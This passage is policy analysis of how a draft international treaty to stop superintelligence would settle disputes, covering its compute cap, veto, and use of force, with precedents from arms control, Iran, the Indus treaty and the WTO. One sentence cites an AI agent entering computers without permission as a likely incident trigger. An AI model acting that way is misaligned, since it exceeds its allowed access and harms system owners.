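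4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can include military strikes.

Under the draft treaty, governments with their own interests in the outcome decide disputes. The draft calls this "adjudicating", but no outsider ever rules. Article XI does not mention a court, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) appears only in the commentary. The commentary describes the Chemical Weapons Convention as encouraging members to refer cases to the ICJ, but that convention requires both sides to agree first. Two members of the AI coalition could also go to the ICJ if both agreed, without any clause in the treaty.

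Scher and colleagues hope that the process is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they use force. But the deadlines cover only the accused's reply and access to the site, not the Technical Body's report or the Council's decision.

### Disputes over the limit of 10²⁴ operations

Many accusations would probably concern Article IV, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over vague wording, and cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

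That precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because both sides knew exactly what the limit was for 16 years before the treaty took effect but could not agree on how to measure an explosion. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, based on seismic readings from abroad. Many seismologists thought the readings exaggerated the explosions, because shock waves travel better through the hard rock under the Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test on its own soil, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

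Inspectors could count operations fairly well in a data centre they already monitor, but they would have to estimate the size of a secret run, perhaps from the site's power use. If they estimated 8×10²³ operations but could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 4×10²³ to 1.6×10²⁴, so the run could be under or over the limit. Article XI gives the Council no standard or burden of proof for settling such a case.

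Time is also short. Take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the model the draft uses as its unit of computing power, running at half their maximum speed:

10²⁴ / (10,000 × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours

The state could finish the illegal run in less than half the time it has to answer the first letter. The draft tries to prevent this by banning clusters of more than 16 such chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips running at full speed would need about two years to reach the limit. An accuser would therefore do better to complain about hidden chips than to wait for evidence of a training run.

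The limit will also need lowering as training becomes more efficient. In an emergency, the director-general can change it at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If either of the two powers refuses to approve it, the old limit returns.

The draft's ban on research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train is much less precise. A division of the Technical Body would decide what the ban covers, again subject to a veto by either power.

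### Force before judgment

Article XII lets any member take protective actions against a state, whether or not that state has joined the treaty, if there is "credible evidence" that the state is building superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the member taking them must publish its reasons. Other members promise not to retaliate.

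The attacker does not need the Council's permission. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can apply the measures in Article XI if it finds the force excessive. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters cheating, and that no treaty could stop a state from protecting itself. Both points are reasonable, but under this rule a state can lose its data centres before anyone has decided whether it broke the treaty.

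The article is also hard to reconcile with the UN Charter, which allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. The draft relies on self-defence, but training a model is not an armed attack, and most governments reject a right to use force against threats that are still distant. The Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Members might argue that they consented to such strikes by joining, but a state outside the treaty has not consented. If such a state sued and the ICJ had jurisdiction, the court could well find the treaty's main means of enforcement unlawful.

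### When the accused sits on the Council

The Council acts by "unanimous consensus" (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026), and the articles on the Council and on disputes do not remove an accused member's vote. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese training run, China could veto the inspection and any finding against it. If the United States then bombed the site, it could veto a finding that the attack was disproportionate.

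With only two members on the Council, barring the accused from voting would leave the accuser to decide the case alone. The Council would need other members to avoid this. The draft allows it to add members but leaves any expansion to negotiation.

Article XI therefore provides for little more than consultation between the United States and China. Each would rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the Technical Body, which must give both countries all its data unfiltered. If either concluded that the other was cheating, it could threaten force against a nuclear-armed state or leave the treaty. A country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, which a government planning to race on AI would be very unlikely to do.

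Abecassis, one of the draft's four authors, compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition formed by former rivals against an urgent common threat. On that view the veto makes sense, because allies don't usually take each other to court and neither power would join if the other could outvote it. But the coalition holds only while both governments believe that superintelligence would destroy them too. If one government came to believe it could control such a system, Article XI would not restrain that government.

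Smaller members have no veto. The Council could make Brazil, for example, give up its chips over Brazil's objection, but only if the United States and China both agreed. A state close to either country might therefore avoid such an order.

### What the chemical weapons treaty does differently

Scher and colleagues modelled Article XI on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. Its Executive Council has 41 elected members and decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. No state has a veto, and Russia lost its seat in a vote in 2023.

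The AI draft requires both powers to approve a challenge inspection. Under Article IX of the chemical convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The convention's rule would suit an AI treaty much better, at least in principle. But no state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, nearly three decades after the convention took effect. A state that requests one takes a large political risk, because it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

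Members have used the milder step of asking for clarification. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries formally asked Russia about the nerve-agent poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The convention gave Russia ten days to answer. Russia met the deadline but clarified little, replying largely with questions of its own. A state could do the same with the AI draft's five-day deadline.

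Syria's case went further. In 2018 the members voted, over Russia's objections, to let the convention's inspectors say who had used chemical weapons there. In 2020 the inspectors found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. Russia could have blocked these steps in the UN Security Council, but it had no veto under the convention. The penalty was mild, and Syria's government did not admit the attacks.

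Article XII of the convention lets the conference of all members recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the UN. The AI draft's commentary attributes these powers to the convention's Executive Council, which makes the draft's own two-member Council seem more similar to that body than it is. The draft could also have copied a provision in the convention's Article XIV that lets the treaty's governing bodies, with the General Assembly's permission, ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion. The United States and China could hardly veto such a request if the AI treaty gave this right to a conference of all its members.

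### Commissions without a judge

The United States and the Soviet Union never let an outsider judge disputes over their nuclear arms treaties. They set up commissions of diplomats and technical experts, where the two sides met in private as equals. The Standing Consultative Commission, created in 1972, handled complaints about the limits on missiles and missile defences. It was most successful at resolving ambiguities. For example, when the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

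The commission did worse with a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty on missile defence did not allow radars there that warned of incoming missiles. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation in 1989, after its leaders decided they wanted better relations with the United States.

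The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, also had a commission. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's canister and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 km. American officials stayed away because looking at a missile on the ground doesn't show how far it can fly. Nobody had the power to order a test, and the United States left the treaty that August. A commission also needs both sides to attend. In November 2022 Russia called off a meeting of the commission for New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. Russia suspended its participation three months later, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

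The United States and China are now closer to building a commission than a court. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the AI dialogue they had agreed on in September had begun. He expects the two sides to exchange warnings about serious incidents and methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

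Even a warning requires some agreed definitions. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger for one is an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. This would give them something like the first step of Article XI, a notice followed by an explanation, without a treaty. Triolo also expects dedicated technical staff, who could later become the experts on a commission.

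### How snapback removed the veto

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 handled the veto more cleverly. Iran limited its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. Under Resolution 2231, if a participant in the deal reported serious non-compliance, the sanctions would therefore return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote.

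Under the Iran nuclear deal, the participants were supposed to try to settle a dispute themselves first. A joint commission had 15 days to resolve it, then foreign ministers had another 15. Either side could also ask for an opinion from an advisory board made up of one member from each side and an independent third. The opinion was not binding, so no outsider could decide whether Iran had broken the deal.

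The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, although it had left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Thirteen of the other fourteen UN Security Council members thought it had lost the right, and the Council's president took no action.

On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and Britain triggered the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. By then, the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that Iran held more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, when the deal allowed 300 kg at 3.67%. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, the Council rejected by the same vote a proposal from Russia and China to delay the sanctions' return by six months. The sanctions came back on the night of 27 September.

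The snapback procedure worked as its designers intended, and no European country needed its veto. It restored the penalties but did not get inspectors back into Iran's damaged nuclear sites. Iran, Russia and China declared snapback void, arguing in part that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves, and no court ruled on that argument. In November, Iran ended an inspection arrangement that it had signed in September.

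An AI treaty could apply the idea to the United States and China if each gained something that the other could take back. Suppose the United States eased its controls on chip exports and China eased its controls on rare earths. If either then reported a violation, the controls would return after 30 days unless both agreed otherwise, so the accused country could not block their return by itself.

The accuser could abuse snapback, however, because its accusation alone would be enough to trigger it. Requiring a finding of fact by an independent technical panel first would reduce that risk. The penalty is also all or nothing, which suits a secret data centre but not a training run that exceeds the limit by 2%.

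### What the Indus dispute shows about separating technical and legal questions

India and Pakistan have used such technical experts for decades. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives Pakistan most of the water from three rivers that flow through India first, and lets India build hydroelectric dams on them within limits on their design. A dispute can go to three levels:

| Level | What it handles | Who decides |
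|---|---|---|
| Permanent Indus Commission | Any question about the treaty | One commissioner from each country, by agreement |
| Neutral expert | Technical "differences" on a list in the treaty, such as a dam's design | An engineer, with binding effect |
| Court of arbitration | Other "disputes", including legal ones | Seven arbitrators, with binding effect |

This worked well for a time. In 2007 a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, approved most of India's design for the Baglihar dam but required several changes. In 2013 arbitrators let India divert water for its Kishenganga plant, as long as it left at least nine cubic metres per second in the river. India took part in both cases, and both countries accepted the results.

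India and Pakistan then disagreed about which level should decide. Pakistan objected to the design of Kishenganga and another plant, Ratle. It asked for a neutral expert in 2015 but switched to arbitration in 2016, while India insisted on the expert. The World Bank, which helps appoint both, paused for years because it feared conflicting rulings. In 2022 it started both procedures at once.

India took part only in the expert's proceedings and called the court illegally constituted. The court unanimously rejected that objection in July 2023 and continued without India. In January 2025 the expert, Michel Lino, found that he too could decide the design questions put to him.

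In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India then announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance". The arbitrators ruled in June that this did not end their jurisdiction, since the treaty continues until both countries agree to replace or end it. In August they interpreted several of the design limits largely as Pakistan wanted. India dismissed both rulings and also stopped attending the expert's meetings, so by early 2026 it was taking part in neither case.

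The Indus Waters Treaty's procedures survived three wars between India and Pakistan, which is strong evidence that neighbours who distrust each other can use an expert. But India eventually abandoned even the procedure it had preferred. A technical expert can keep a small dispute from becoming political, but can do little to protect the procedure from a political crisis that begins elsewhere. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly lead a member of an AI treaty to abandon its procedures.

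The argument over which level should decide a dispute would also recur. Suppose a country trains ten models with 2×10²³ operations each and then merges them into one. An expert could establish the total of 2×10²⁴ from the logs, but whether this counts as one run above the limit or ten below it depends on the treaty's wording. The accused country might therefore demand arbitrators, while its accuser might insist on the expert. The treaty should name one person to assign each question to the expert or the arbitrators within days, and make that choice final. The expert could then go first, and the arbitrators would be bound by the expert's figures.

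### Three other proposals

Other proposals would put different bodies in charge. In a survey led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, the World Internet Conference recommends a UN-centred system with binding arbitration. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that would let developers exceed a compute threshold under strict oversight. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole countries and limiting trade with those that are not certified.

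| Proposal | Who finds the facts | Who decides | What enforces the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The Technical Body, and American and Chinese intelligence | The United States and China, by consensus | Loss of chips, sanctions, and in the end force |
| World Internet Conference | International monitoring and reporting, partly modelled on nuclear inspections | Arbitrators, on the model of the WTO | Mainly damage to a state's reputation |
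| Scholefield and colleagues | Auditors of models, security and company governance | A network of government AI safety institutes | Orders to pause development |
| Trager and colleagues | An international organisation that audits countries' regulation | The same organisation, by granting or withholding a certificate | Other members' limits on trade |

The World Internet Conference comes closest to proposing a real court. Its proposed procedure would be open to companies, researchers and the public as well as governments. But its recommendations don't name a tribunal or anyone to enforce its awards. The WTO, the proposal's main model, still has no working appeal body.

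The WTO's remedy would also fit AI badly. If the losing country does not comply with a ruling, the winner can raise tariffs by an amount that matches the trade it lost. In 2019, arbitrators let the United States impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year over subsidies to Airbus. An illegal training run may not reduce other countries' trade until the model causes serious harm, so arbitrators would have no loss on which to base the tariffs.

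Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, no state would have to accuse another. The institutes could pause a project when an audit showed unacceptable risk, before it led to a diplomatic dispute. This is an advantage, but it depends heavily on the audits. As Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, evaluations are an immature science, and Britain's institute has stated that they cannot certify a system as safe.

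The experts they review also disagree about the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti suggests designing tests that would clearly convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether it helps amateurs make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed treaties of their own, would require developers to supply positive evidence of safety. The institutes are national bodies, so the treaty would also need a rule for cases in which the American institute clears an American model and the Chinese one objects.

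Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would check whether each country has adequate rules and enforces them, rather than judge individual models. Each country would deal with its own developers. Members would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. In 2014 American regulators decided that India's oversight of its airlines fell short of international standards, and barred those airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and got its rating back in 2015. The regulators could enforce their decision without a court because they controlled access to American airports.

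An uncertified country could complain to the WTO that the trade limits discriminate against it, but there is some precedent for allowing such limits. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as effectively as the United States did, after rejecting an earlier version because it was too rigid and treated some countries unfairly.

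Certification also makes the state that has lost its certificate the one that needs a ruling. It stays shut out until it persuades someone to restore the certificate, so it has good reason to appear before an appeals panel and provide evidence. China lost little by boycotting the South China Sea arbitration, but a country that boycotted this panel would go on losing trade. The pressure would be weakest on the United States, because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and few countries would stop trading with it over a missing certificate.
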